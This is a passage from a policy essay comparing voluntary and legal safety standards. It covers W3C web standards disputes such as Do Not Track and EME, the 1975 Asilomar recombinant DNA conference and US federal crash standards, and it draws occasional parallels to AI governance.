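By October Berners-Lee had come out against royalties. The Register's *Berners Lee* (2001) named IBM's lawyers as the main obstacle and quoted a developer who warned that fees would inevitably produce a rival standards body. The W3C added open-source representatives to the group and, in February 2002, removed the fee option from the draft. W3C's *World Wide Web Consortium Releases New Draft of Patent Policy* (2002) acknowledged that many members still wanted an exception for technology available only for a fee. Two members of the group had formally objected to the 2001 draft, but InternetNews' *The Royalty-Frees Have It at W3C* (2002) found no formal objections to the later version. The W3C approved the policy in May 2003, three and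 a half years after the group started work. The February 2004 version is nearly identical.

The W3C patent policy (W3C, 2004) requires every participant in a working group to license, free of charge, its "essential claims", the patent claims that nobody could implement the standard without infringing. The licence is open to anyone in the world and lasts for the life of the patent, even if the company later leaves. The IETF, by contrast, asks participants only to disclose their patents.

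Companies kept considerable control over their patents. They must license only the patent claims that cannot be avoided when implementing standards from working groups they have joined. A company may suspend its licence to anyone who sues it over a patent essential to a W3C standard. Companies also have a short time to back out. If a group publishes its first draft on 1 January, a participant can resign by 1 April with no obligation to license, or stay and, by 31 May, name particular patents it refuses to license. Later deadlines apply to material the group adds afterwards. If a patent blocks a standard, an advisory group can tell the engineers to design around it, recommend ending the work or, after public review, propose an exception. The chair of the patent group, Daniel Weitzner, said in W3C's *World Wide Web Consortium Approves Patent Policy* (2003) that an exception would need nearly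 unanimous support.

Rival companies made legally binding commitments to give up licensing revenue. But each company also received free licences from all the others in the group, and most earned far more from the web's growth than they could have earned from royalties. Open-source developers also had some power, because their Apache software ran more than half of the world's websites and a standard that Apache could not implement would have been unlikely to succeed.

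### Do Not Track

Do Not Track began outside the W3C. In 2009 the security researchers Christopher Soghoian, Sid Stamm and Dan Kaminsky made a prototype that added a short line to each request Firefox sent to a website. The final version of the line, "DNT: 1", meant that the user did not want to be tracked. Hoyt (2020), in *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track*, quotes Soghoian as saying that Stamm wrote the first version in a few minutes and that the hard part was what advertising networks would do when they received the signal. Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari all offered the setting by April 2011, and Chrome followed in November 2012.

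Microsoft proposed that the W3C standardise the signal, and almost a hundred people attended a workshop on the subject at Princeton in April 2011, according to W3C's *Explanatory memorandum*. The Tracking Protection Working Group started that September. Advertisers had a reason to take part because the US Federal Trade Commission had called for such a mechanism and Congress might have imposed one. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, which represents the American online advertising industry, promised at a White House event to honour a browser signal.

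The group then had to decide what the signal required. Many advertising companies already offered an opt-out that stopped them from using a person's browsing history to choose advertisements but let them keep collecting it. Advertisers wanted Do Not Track to mean something similar. Privacy advocates wanted the collection itself to stop, at least by third parties, meaning companies other than the site the user had chosen to visit. AdExchanger's *Privacy Advocate Jonathan Mayer Has Had It With ‘Do Not Track’* reported that the participants could not even agree on a definition of "tracking". An article in AdExchanger complained that a rule against third parties would stop small advertising firms but let Google, Facebook and Amazon keep collecting data through their own buttons and sites, a fairer complaint than privacy advocates usually admitted.

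Browser makers were divided, because Google sold far more advertising than its rivals did. In May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers objected that a default reflected Microsoft's preference rather than the user's. Roy Fielding, an editor of the specification, agreed and changed the Apache web server to discard the signal when it came from Internet Explorer 10. Microsoft kept the default until April 2015.

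The Digital Advertising Alliance left the W3C's Do Not Track working group in September 2013, the same month as Peter Swire, one of the chairs. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* reported that the W3C promised to continue the work and that Swire doubted it would succeed. The remaining members finished the technical part. W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) says it was substantially complete in 2013 and became a Candidate Recommendation in August 2015. On 17 January 2019, Jia (2019) announced on the W3C's behalf that the group had closed because "adoption has not proceeded".

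Sites could ignore the Do Not Track signal because nothing broke when they did. A server that departs from TLS fails to connect, but one that ignores "DNT: 1" delivers the same page, and the user cannot see what happens to the data afterwards. From 2014, California required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, and many disclosed that they did nothing. Twitter honoured it for years but stopped in May 2017. Hoyt cites a finding by the search company DuckDuckGo that about 23 percent of American adults had turned the setting on by November 2018, so a lack of demand does not explain why sites ignored it.

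Privacy advocates later tried nearly the same technology with Global Privacy Control, another line that a browser adds to its requests. This time, California regulations required companies to treat the signal as a use of residents' legal right to stop the sale of their data. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things.

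### Encrypted Media Extensions

Film studios will not license their films to a streaming service unless it uses copy protection. For years, viewers had to install plug-ins for this. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) moved copy protection into the browser. A web page uses EME to pass encrypted video and keys to a decryption module, which is sealed software that usually comes from a large company such as Google or Microsoft. EME standardises the messages between the page and the module, while the module's maker decides how it works internally.

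W3C (2017) argued that people would watch protected films anyway, and that a browser was safer than a plug-in or a separate application because it can limit what the decryption software sees. It also pointed out that browsers were free to leave EME out. Netflix, Microsoft and the American film and recording industries supported EME.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, led the opposition. Its appeal letter, EFF (2017), was based on laws such as section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbid people to bypass copy protection even for otherwise legal purposes. The maker of a decryption module could therefore sue a researcher who takes it apart to look for security flaws. The W3C's promise of safety depended on the browser containing the module, and EFF argued that outsiders could not check this without legal risk. American regulators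 had exempted some good-faith security research since 2016, but that exemption must be renewed every three years and does not apply in other countries.

Besides security, EFF raised concerns about accessibility and competition. A program could scan a whole film library for flashing scenes that might trigger epileptic seizures, but it would first have to break the protection on any protected video. The makers of decryption modules license them only to companies that accept their conditions, which makes it harder for a new browser or video player to offer anything the incumbents dislike.

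EFF asked for a covenant in which members would promise not to use these laws against people whose actions were otherwise legal. According to InfoQ (2017), it offered to drop its opposition to EME in return. Berners-Lee approved publication without the covenant in July 2017. EFF appealed, and Mercier (2017) announced that more than 5 percent of members had backed its request for a vote. In September, 108 members voted to uphold the decision, 57 voted against and 20 abstained. The decision therefore had the support of 58 percent of ballots cast, or 65 percent excluding abstentions. Fewer than half of the W3C's more than 400 members voted. EFF resigned after the W3C published the Recommendation on 18 September.

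Like the patent policy, the covenant asked members to promise not to use certain legal rights against people who build on or examine a standard. Members agreed to the patent policy in 2003 but not to the covenant in 2017. The people who stood to gain from the covenant were mostly researchers, disabled viewers and companies that did not exist yet, and they had little to offer in exchange. They also could not threaten to withhold their work, as the Apache developers could, because most browsers had shipped EME before the vote.

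### The accessibility guidelines

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) describe how to build pages that people with disabilities can use. The W3C published version 1.0 in May 1999, 2.0 in December 2008, 2.1 in June 2018 and 2.2 in October 2023. The requirements come in three levels, and the middle one, AA, is the usual target.

Many of the requirements are things a program can test. Text must stand out from its background, for example, and WCAG measures this with the ratio

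(*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05),

where *L*₁ is the relative brightness of the lighter colour and *L*₂ that of the darker, on a scale from 0 to 1. Black on white scores 1.05 / 0.05 = 21. Level AA asks for at least 4.5 for ordinary text.

The guidelines were voluntary, and most private companies treated them that way. Governments did not:

- **United States, federal agencies.** Rules issued in December 2000 borrowed heavily from WCAG 1.0. An update of January 2017 adopted WCAG 2.0 at level AA, with effect from January 2018.
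- **United States, state and local government.** A Justice Department rule of April 2024 requires WCAG 2.1 at level AA. It originally set deadlines of April 2026 for larger bodies and April 2027 for smaller ones.
- **European Union, public bodies.** A directive of 2016 covered existing public websites from September 2020, through a European standard that incorporates WCAG.
- **European Union, private companies.** The European Accessibility Act of 2019 has applied to online shops, banks and some other businesses since June 2025.

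No US federal regulation applies WCAG to private businesses in general, but plaintiffs file thousands of lawsuits a year over inaccessible websites, and settlements often refer to the guidelines.

Compliance with WCAG is poor. Every year WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, runs an automated test on the home pages of a million popular websites. It found WCAG failures on 97.8 percent of them in 2019 and on 94.8 percent in 2025. The true rates are higher, because software can detect only some kinds of failure. Most of these sites belonged to private owners, and the 2025 test took place before the European Accessibility Act applied, so the survey is weak evidence of what a legal requirement can achieve. American government sites have fewer errors than average. But enforcement mostly begins only after someone complains, whereas a carmaker has to certify that each car meets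 the legal crash standards before selling it.

Writing the guidelines into law also made them hard to change. In *Safe on Paper*, pawn002 describes building a colour-contrast tool that spread through American federal agencies. The official contrast ratio takes too little account of the size and weight of the text, and it passes some combinations that people with low vision struggle to read. A newer formula does better, but a team that relied on it could break the existing regulations. The W3C has been drafting WCAG 3, the next major version, since 2021. pawn002 expects AI safety benchmarks to become similarly hard to change once purchasing rules refer to them.

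### Protections that browsers adopted unprompted

These cases suggest that W3C members agree where their interests meet. Browser security shows that they can also adopt a rule to protect outsiders without a law behind it, though the earlier cases suggest that a law is needed. Web Authentication, which became a Recommendation in March 2019, lets people sign in with a cryptographic key instead of a password. The user's device makes a separate key pair for each site, keeps the private key and gives the site the public key. When the user returns, the device signs a random challenge to prove that it holds the private key, and the browser allows this only on the site the key was made for. A fake bank site therefore gets nothing that a thief could use on the real one. Chrome, Firefox and Edge all supported the standard in 2018, before it was final, and no law required them to.

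Web Authentication protects ordinary users, but it also serves Google and Microsoft, which run some of the world's largest collections of user accounts and pay for the damage when thieves break into them. The companies' own interests explain most of the standard's progress.

The browsers' later measures against tracking are a harder case for the theory, because they hurt other companies. While Do Not Track was failing, Apple began to limit the cookies that third parties use to follow people between sites. Hoyt records that Mozilla added similar protection to Firefox in September 2019 and that Microsoft put tracking prevention into its new Edge browser in January 2020. No law required this. These companies did not need the advertisers' consent, since a browser can refuse to store any cookie, and none of them depended on advertising the way Google did. Google announced in 2020 that Chrome would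 phase out third-party cookies within two years. It postponed the change several times while Britain's competition authority examined whether it would favour Google's own advertising business, and abandoned the plan in April 2025.

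## The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA

In 1974 a group of biologists asked their competitors not to do certain experiments because of a danger nobody had yet observed, and as far as anyone knows the competitors agreed. Browser makers, by contrast, argue over products that people already use.

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes that leave matching ends, so that a fragment from a frog or a fruit fly would stick to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. A biologist who put the plasmid into a bacterium and let the bacterium multiply soon had billions of copies of the fragment to study. Biologists usually used *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut, where they can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. They feared that an *E. coli*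 carrying a gene from a cancer virus, or a gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, would escape from a laboratory and spread.

### The moratorium

By 1972 Paul Berg of Stanford University had joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, to DNA from *E. coli*. The next step was to put the result into living *E. coli*. His student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, and Robert Pollack, who taught there, telephoned Berg to object. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) collects the participants' recollections of what followed. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and dropped the plan because most of them disliked it. David Baltimore, a virologist who advised him, thought the probability of harm was small but could not argue that it was zero. Pollack later admitted that he was free to worry because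 his career did not depend on the technique.

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described a much easier method at a scientific conference. Attendees voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. Meanwhile, biologists were writing to ask for plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reported that some of them planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

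The committee published its answer as a letter in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- making plasmids that could give bacteria a toxin or a resistance to antibiotics that they did not already have
- joining DNA from cancer viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself

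The committee asked only for careful thought before anyone put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. It acknowledged in its letter that the risk was potential, not demonstrated, and that some worthwhile research would suffer. Baltimore later explained that the committee had held back on animal DNA for strategic reasons, because the arguments against it were vaguer and fewer people would have accepted a ban.

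The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that scientists observed it universally. Grace says the same, but her evidence is mostly Berg's own writing, and nobody was inspecting laboratories. The claim is still believable. Four of the eleven signatories (Boyer, Stanley Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness) had done experiments that the letter cited as the cause for concern, so several of the people best able to break the moratorium had asked for it. Biologists also get credit by publishing, so a secret experiment would have earned them none. The moratorium also lasted only seven months before the conference replaced it with provisional rules, although James Watson, who had signed the letter and soon regretted it, remembered waiting about two years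 to do the work he wanted.

### The meeting

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) counts 155 participants: 83 from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from similar institutions abroad, and 21 from the press. Attendance was by invitation, mostly for people doing or considering the research, plus experts on particular hazards. Working groups of four to six specialists had prepared papers on each area beforehand.

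For three days the scientists agreed on little. On the last evening several lawyers spoke. One of them, Roger Dworkin, explained who would be liable if an experiment harmed someone, and the audience also learned that Labor Department inspectors could fine a careless laboratory. Dworkin thought any lawyer would have found his talk elementary, but it frightened the scientists, and Berg believed it changed the outcome.

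The five organisers drafted a statement overnight. They expected to lose a vote on it and planned to present it as their own document, but in the final session one of them, Sydney Brenner, called for a show of hands. By one observer's count, no section drew more than five or six votes against. Cohen, who voted no, remembered only Watson and Joshua Lederberg joining him. He also thought people who disagreed were afraid to say so, and Boyer called the week a nightmare. The organisers rewrote the text after everyone had gone home, and at least one participant complained that it had changed significantly.

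### Matching containment to risk

The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) is based on the principle that the containment of an experiment should match its estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment means laboratory precautions, from coats and gloves to air locks. Biological containment means using bacteria and vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry the new DNA) that cannot live or spread outside the laboratory. Each containment level added precautions to those of the level below.

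| Level | Kind of experiment | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | None required |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes, where the result is unlikely to be more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray | Existing strains, until safer ones become available |
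| Moderate | Random fragments of DNA from mammals or birds; DNA from animal viruses | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure kept below that outside | Strains much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could produce a severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested strains that grow only in the laboratory |

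Some feasible experiments did not qualify for any containment level, and the organisers said that nobody should do them yet. These were cloning DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

Physical and biological containment could partly replace each other. A biologist with a well-characterised piece of DNA from a harmless virus could use existing strains in a moderate-risk laboratory, or move to a low-risk laboratory once safer strains existed. This was possible because an outbreak requires a bacterium both to escape the laboratory and to survive outside it. If one bacterium in a million escapes, and one in a hundred million of those can survive, then only one in 10¹⁴ does both, provided that the barriers fail independently. The conference agreed that anyone who developed safer strains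 would share them free with all interested researchers, rather than keep them as a private advantage.

The organisers also described the risk levels as interim. They recommended strict standards at the beginning and expected to tighten or relax them as evidence came in. They proposed annual workshops and gave high priority to experiments on whether laboratory bacteria could survive in nature, about which they knew very little. They wrote that it was "this ignorance that has compelled us" to be cautious. This is evidence against the claim that nobody has set standards for something its own makers understand so little. The biologists could write usable rules in four days without knowing how likely the feared accidents were, because they only had to judge which experiments were more dangerous than others, not measure how dangerous each one was. They did at least know that an accident would mean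 the escape of an organism, and they knew how laboratories had contained dangerous organisms before.

The organisers had drafted a section on monitoring compliance, but the participants never discussed it. Because it mainly concerned American institutions, the organisers left it out of the published statement and sent the Academy an outline separately.

### How the rules came to bind

The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met on 28 February 1975, the day after the conference. It took sixteen months to turn four pages of principles into detailed rules. When a draft of July 1975 appeared to weaken some precautions, 48 biologists signed a petition against it, and the committee revised the text. The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, three years after the conference at which Boyer had described his method. The guidelines numbered the physical containment levels P1 to P4 and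 set a standard that no more than one cell in a hundred million of the safer strains should be able to maintain a cloned fragment in hostile test conditions. Graded biosafety levels later became standard in laboratories, and Anthropic borrowed the idea for its AI safety levels.

The guidelines were not law, but biologists had to follow them because the NIH funded only institutions that complied and could withdraw money from any that did not. Baltimore recalled that the agency supplied more than 90 percent of the money for such research, and two large private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, also required compliance. The field was small, eminent scientists backed the rules, and journals had published the warnings, so the field had most of the features that Loke associated with successful self-governance. The voluntary pause had worked without enforcement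 by funders, but it covered only two types of experiment and asked people to wait for months, while the guidelines had to last for years and covered nearly everyone's daily work.

The rules loosened quickly. In his memoir, Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, dates the revision of the guidelines to 1976–78 and the winding down of the controversy to 1979–81. By 2010 the NIH had modified the guidelines nearly 30 times. Berg and another organiser, Maxine Singer, wrote in 1995 that most recombinant DNA experiments had become unregulated and that good high schools taught them. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace in 2015 that the recommendations were still in effect and that every experiment went through approval. Berg told her the same year that the general rules had withered away and that the committee mainly oversaw gene therapy. Church may have been thinking of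 the local biosafety committees that still review such work at many institutions.

### Companies

The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, which did most of their work without NIH money. A few companies had sent people to Asilomar. One was Eli Lilly, the main American producer of insulin, which hoped that bacteria could make the hormone. Many critics expected industry to ignore the guidelines.

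Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry followed every recommendation of the NIH committee. Berg said that industry complied more closely than almost any academic centre. He thought companies had good reason to, because their laboratories were in the middle of towns and neighbours would have picketed a firm if they learned it was evading the safety rules. Companies could also afford better facilities than universities. Berg said that most companies had nobody who understood the technique for the first five or ten years, so they had little to gain by moving faster than the rules allowed.

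This part of the Asilomar record bears most directly on what rival companies will do, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes mainly from accounts that two of the conference's organisers gave forty years later, and neither describes an inspection. Still, nothing in Grace's sources contradicts them, and the incentives they describe are plausible. The companies were following rules that others had written. Those rules were getting easier to follow, and bacterial insulin was in human trials by 1980.

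### Breaches, and the dispute in Cambridge

The rules did bind universities, but universities broke them more than once. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes in detail a breach at the University of California, San Francisco. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich cloned the rat insulin gene there, the first time anyone had captured a mammalian gene this way. He used a plasmid that the NIH committee had provisionally approved in January but the agency's director had not yet certified. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, cloned the gene for rat growth hormone in the same plasmid. The group learned of the breach on 1 March. William Rutter, who headed the laboratory, discussed the matter with an NIH deputy director, and on 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He then repeated the work with a plasmid that the NIH certified in April and that Cook-Deegan describes as technically inferior and less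 safe.

In May the university held a triumphant press conference and did not mention the breach. It became public in the autumn, when The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the group had finished so quickly when a Harvard team doing similar work took much longer. As far as anyone knows, the breach endangered nobody. It matters because of the motive, as two groups were racing for the same result and the strict procedure took longer.

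Cook-Deegan's other cases include experiments at Harvard without the signed agreement that the NIH required from institutions. They also include Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who in 1980 put recombinant DNA into patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. He lost his post as head of a division, and the NIH enforced its guidelines by withdrawing some of his funding.

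People who lived near the laboratories did not take part in the Asilomar conference. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held hearings on whether to allow the research. Singer testified that the NIH guidelines were sufficient, but the council imposed a three-month ban, later extended to six months, and appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. The board reached much the same conclusion as the scientists. In early 1977 the council lifted the ban and passed an ordinance that gave the NIH guidelines legal force for recombinant DNA work in the city, by companies as well as universities. Several other local governments also imposed moratoria.

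Congress considered doing the same for the whole country. Two bills were before it by March 1977, fourteen more followed over the next few years, and many people thought a law was inevitable, but none passed. Lobbying by scientists, and two years in which nothing went wrong, probably did more to prevent a law than the prospect of profit, which Berg credits. He says the concerns disappeared when Genentech, the company Boyer had helped found in 1976, first sold shares to the public and everyone saw that the technology would be profitable. But Genentech did so only in October 1980, and the main legislative effort had failed by the end of 1978.

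### Grace's investigation

People who want scientists to govern a new technology often cite Asilomar as proof that they can. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that studies risks from AI, published Grace's study to test this claim. She worked from histories, published recollections and four interviews, two of them with Berg and Baltimore. MIRI said when announcing the study that nobody had independently vetted its conclusions.

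Grace found that Asilomar shared several of the features that make efforts to prepare for dangerous AI look unpromising. The danger was fairly new, experts had to reason about it without data, they could get little feedback short of an accident, and most of the precautions would have been useless if the danger was imaginary. The exception was better laboratory habits. Biochemists new to the field had been sucking up cultures by mouth and pouring bacteria down the sink, to the horror of microbiologists, and the guidelines put a stop to this. Asilomar differed from preparations for advanced AI in its timing. The organisers dealt with experiments that people were about to do and left more distant dangers for later, and Grace found no sign that they were preparing for anything fifteen or more years away.

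She then asked whether the conference had succeeded. It achieved its immediate aims: scientists observed the pause, the participants agreed on recommendations, the NIH adopted them, and researchers developed the safer strains. But it did not avert a disaster, because recombinant DNA turned out to be fairly safe. Berg wrote in 2004 that biologists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Scientists still disagree about whether those at Asilomar should have known that the risk was low. Berg recalled that most committee members expected little or no risk, but guarding against an improbable catastrophe can still be sensible.

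Grace doubts that the precautions would have been enough if the danger had been real and extreme. Suppose that a dangerous organism escapes about once a month, and that elaborate precautions halve the chance. They would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but would delay the harm from one that destroys civilisation by only about a month. The biological barrier was also weaker than its designers believed. Scientists usually disabled *E. coli* by removing a gene that it needed to make some nutrient, so that it would starve outside the laboratory. Church and his colleagues later showed that the disabled bacteria could live on what ordinary *E. coli* spilled when they broke open, and ordinary *E. coli* are common in sewers and guts, where an escaped strain would end up. The survival figure in the arithmetic above was therefore too low.

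The popular story is therefore right about what the scientists did but much weaker on what they achieved. They voluntarily held back research they wanted to do and followed the rules well, though not perfectly. The episode cannot show that such rules prevent disasters, because there was no disaster to prevent. Grace thinks it uncertain whether the same people would have accepted an indefinite halt, since many wanted to get on with their work and a significant minority held that nobody should ever restrict science. Berg and Watson both noticed that participants readily saw the risks in other people's experiments but seldom in their own.

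### The critics

Watson came to think the whole exercise had been a mistake. Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, quotes him as calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response". By 1977 even Berg was telling a senator that the political consequences had become nightmarish.

Most later critics, however, argue that the scientists gave up too little. The historian Sheldon Krimsky pointed out in 1982 that the participants came mostly from fields that stood to benefit from the research. The health sciences had little representation, environmental groups had none, and there was no open call for evidence of risks. The agenda was also narrow. Baltimore announced at the opening session that the meeting would not cover the genetic engineering of humans or the use of the technique in weapons. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer objected in 1975 that nobody had explicitly considered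 the wider social and ethical implications (quoted in Inf'OGM, 2025). Krimsky added that the meeting focused on experiments the participants wanted to do and ignored commercial uses.

The third complaint is that the scientists were motivated by a wish to avoid government regulation. Brenner repeatedly warned the meeting that if it did nothing, the government would step in, and in 1976 Singer wrote that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation". *Taking responsibility*, an essay on the conference's legacy, argues that this kind of self-regulation protects scientists' autonomy in the short run but has ended up creating distrust.

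Berg and Baltimore answered most of these criticisms. They kept to laboratory safety because the participants had expertise in it and could agree on it. Both cited later attempts to hold similar conferences on stem cells, which failed because people disagreed about religion and ethics rather than hazards. One working group had called for an international treaty against military uses, so weapons and human engineering were not left out for lack of interest. On secrecy, more than a tenth of the participants were journalists, who could join the discussions and publish freely afterwards. Singer preferred guidelines to legislation partly because rules would have to change as knowledge grew and a statute would be inflexible, and the rapid loosening of the guidelines supports her view. None of this refutes the charge of self-interest, but self-interest and public safety coincided here, since the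 best way to avoid a law was to write convincing rules. The narrow agenda seems to me the more serious criticism, and it is also the reason the meeting could finish in four days.

In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar for a 50th-anniversary conference that its organisers designed with these criticisms in mind. Cernea Clark (2025) reports in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that regulators, social scientists, entrepreneurs and artists joined the biologists, along with a cohort of 60 younger participants. This time the programme included biological weapons, AI and organisms intended for release into the environment. The historian Luis Campos, the lead organiser, told the audience that people remember 1975 in three incompatible ways: as a model of responsible self-government, as needless damage to science, or as an elitist manoeuvre to escape oversight. The meeting had no moratorium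 to settle and did not try to produce one set of rules. Participants drafted statements called "entreaties", and the organisers would publish any that at least 30 participants agreed to sign.

The 2025 Asilomar meeting had a wider guest list than the 1975 one, but some of the biologists who attended were frustrated that it had not gone further. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reported on an open statement that disputed the meeting's democratic legitimacy while it was still in session. Including more people and subjects seems to have made decisions harder to reach, and the 1975 meeting reached one partly because it left out those most likely to prevent it.

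### Scientists, not companies

Asilomar was an agreement among scientists. No company signed the 1974 letter, and no company gave up a product or a sale because of it. The scientists competed mainly for discoveries, though some also had commercial interests. Cohen and Boyer applied for a patent on their method in the same year that they signed the letter. A pause that everyone observed delayed all the scientists but left their relative positions much the same, and almost all of them depended on one funder. A company that stops work still has to pay its staff and answer to its investors, and it may permanently lose customers.

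Asilomar therefore shows that competitors have voluntarily held back dangerous work, but not that rival companies have ever agreed to slow down. It is also a good precedent for writing safety rules before anyone can measure the danger.

Martin Rees, the British astronomer, and Berg both doubted that the method would work once companies were involved. Rees wrote in 2003 that a voluntary consensus would be far harder to reach than in 1975, because the field had grown and commercial pressure had sharpened the competition. Berg wrote in 2008 that publicly funded scientists should agree on rules with the public as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". He also recalled that companies followed the NIH guidelines better than universities did, but those companies entered a field that already had rules.

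## Crash standards set by law

Unlike the first biotechnology companies, US carmakers had been competing for more than half a century before Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for every new car. By then almost 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads.

### Before 1966

Engineers from rival car companies had long written standards together in the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). Its early successes were interoperability standards, such as common screw threads that let a garage use the same bolts on different makes of car. The SAE also published safety standards for parts such as lamps, brake hoses and seat belts. Many of the safety features on 1965 cars followed SAE standards, according to *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024). But companies were free to ignore the standards,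 and each decided for itself how well its cars should protect people in a crash.

Most companies saw little profit in safety. Ford promoted seat belts and padded dashboards for its 1956 models, but Chevrolet outsold it that year, and many people in the industry concluded that safety didn't sell. The encyclopedia article *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* records a complaint by members of Congress that safety door latches became standard equipment only ten years after they were clearly feasible and desirable. Latches are cheap, so cost alone can hardly explain the delay.

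Congress first passed laws on single parts, covering brake fluid in 1962 and seat belts in 1963. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of blaming drivers for injuries that better design would have prevented. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president, James Roche, apologised to a Senate subcommittee. The carmakers' association asked Congress to rely on voluntary standards, but by then Congress would not agree. According to a legislative history at the University of Delaware, the Senate voted 76–0 and the House 371–0 for a law much stricter than the Johnson administration had proposed. Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966.

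### How a federal standard works

The US *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* requires every standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms. A standard is a minimum level of performance, so the regulator specifies what a car must do in a test and, in principle, leaves the design to the manufacturer. In the frontal test in Standard 208, the rule on protecting occupants, a laboratory runs a car into a fixed barrier with instrumented dummies in the front seats, and the readings from the dummies must stay below set limits. The manufacturer can largely choose how to meet those limits, whether with better belts or a front end that crumples more gradually.

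In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a car meets every applicable standard and fixes a permanent label to it, without the government approval that European countries require before a car goes on sale. It is illegal for a company to issue a certificate that it has reason to know is false. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has run the system since 1970, buys some new cars each year and pays outside laboratories to test them. Its inspectors can also enter factories and examine records.

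The original fine was $1,000 per car, up to $400,000 for a related series of violations, so a company that sold a million noncompliant cars would have paid at most 40 cents for each. Congress has since raised the maximum above $100 million, but recalls can still cost a company far more. Under the 1966 Act, a manufacturer that found a safety defect had to notify owners by certified mail, and the government could order it to do so. It also had to buy back unsold cars from dealers or supply the parts to fix them. From 1974, manufacturers also had to repair customers' cars free of charge.

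Self-certification depends on honest data. Takata, a Japanese supplier, gave carmakers false test reports on airbag inflators that could burst and throw metal fragments into the car. Crash tests of new cars were unlikely to reveal the danger, because the propellant deteriorated over years of heat and humidity. The inflators killed more than two dozen people in the United States, and the recall covered about 67 million inflators.

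The law also reduced the competitive risk of adding safety equipment. Simons and colleagues attribute $1,604 of the price of an average 2019 passenger car to equipment that federal standards brought in. A company that raised its prices that much by itself would risk losing buyers to cheaper rivals, but the risk is much smaller when every rival has to meet the same standards. The Act also barred states from setting different standards for the same aspect of performance, so carmakers did not have to follow fifty sets of rules.

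The regulators had to issue their first standards by 31 January 1967, less than five months after Johnson signed the Act. They could meet that deadline only because the Act required them to start from existing standards. The engineers' voluntary work thus shaped rules that companies had to follow by law.

### Standard 208

Later standards took much longer. The 1967 version of Standard 208 only required seat belts, and most people left them unfastened. Regulators therefore turned to "passive restraints", which protect people who do nothing. The two kinds were airbags and automatic seat belts, which stay attached to the door and wrap around the occupant when it closes. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co*, counted about 60 official notices in the dispute that followed.

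| Year | What happened | Years since the 1969 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Regulators require seat belts | – |
| 1969 | They propose passive restraints | 0 |
| 1972 | They set a deadline of August 1975 for all new cars | 3 |
| 1976 | Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspends the requirement | 7 |
| 1977 | His successor, Brock Adams, reinstates it for 1982–84 models | 8 |
| 1981 | NHTSA rescinds it | 12 |
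| 1983 | The Supreme Court rejects the rescission | 14 |
| 1984 | Secretary Elizabeth Dole issues a new requirement | 15 |
| 1989 | The requirement reaches all new cars | 20 |
| 1991 | Congress orders airbags | 22 |
| 1997 | The airbag requirement reaches all new cars | 28 |

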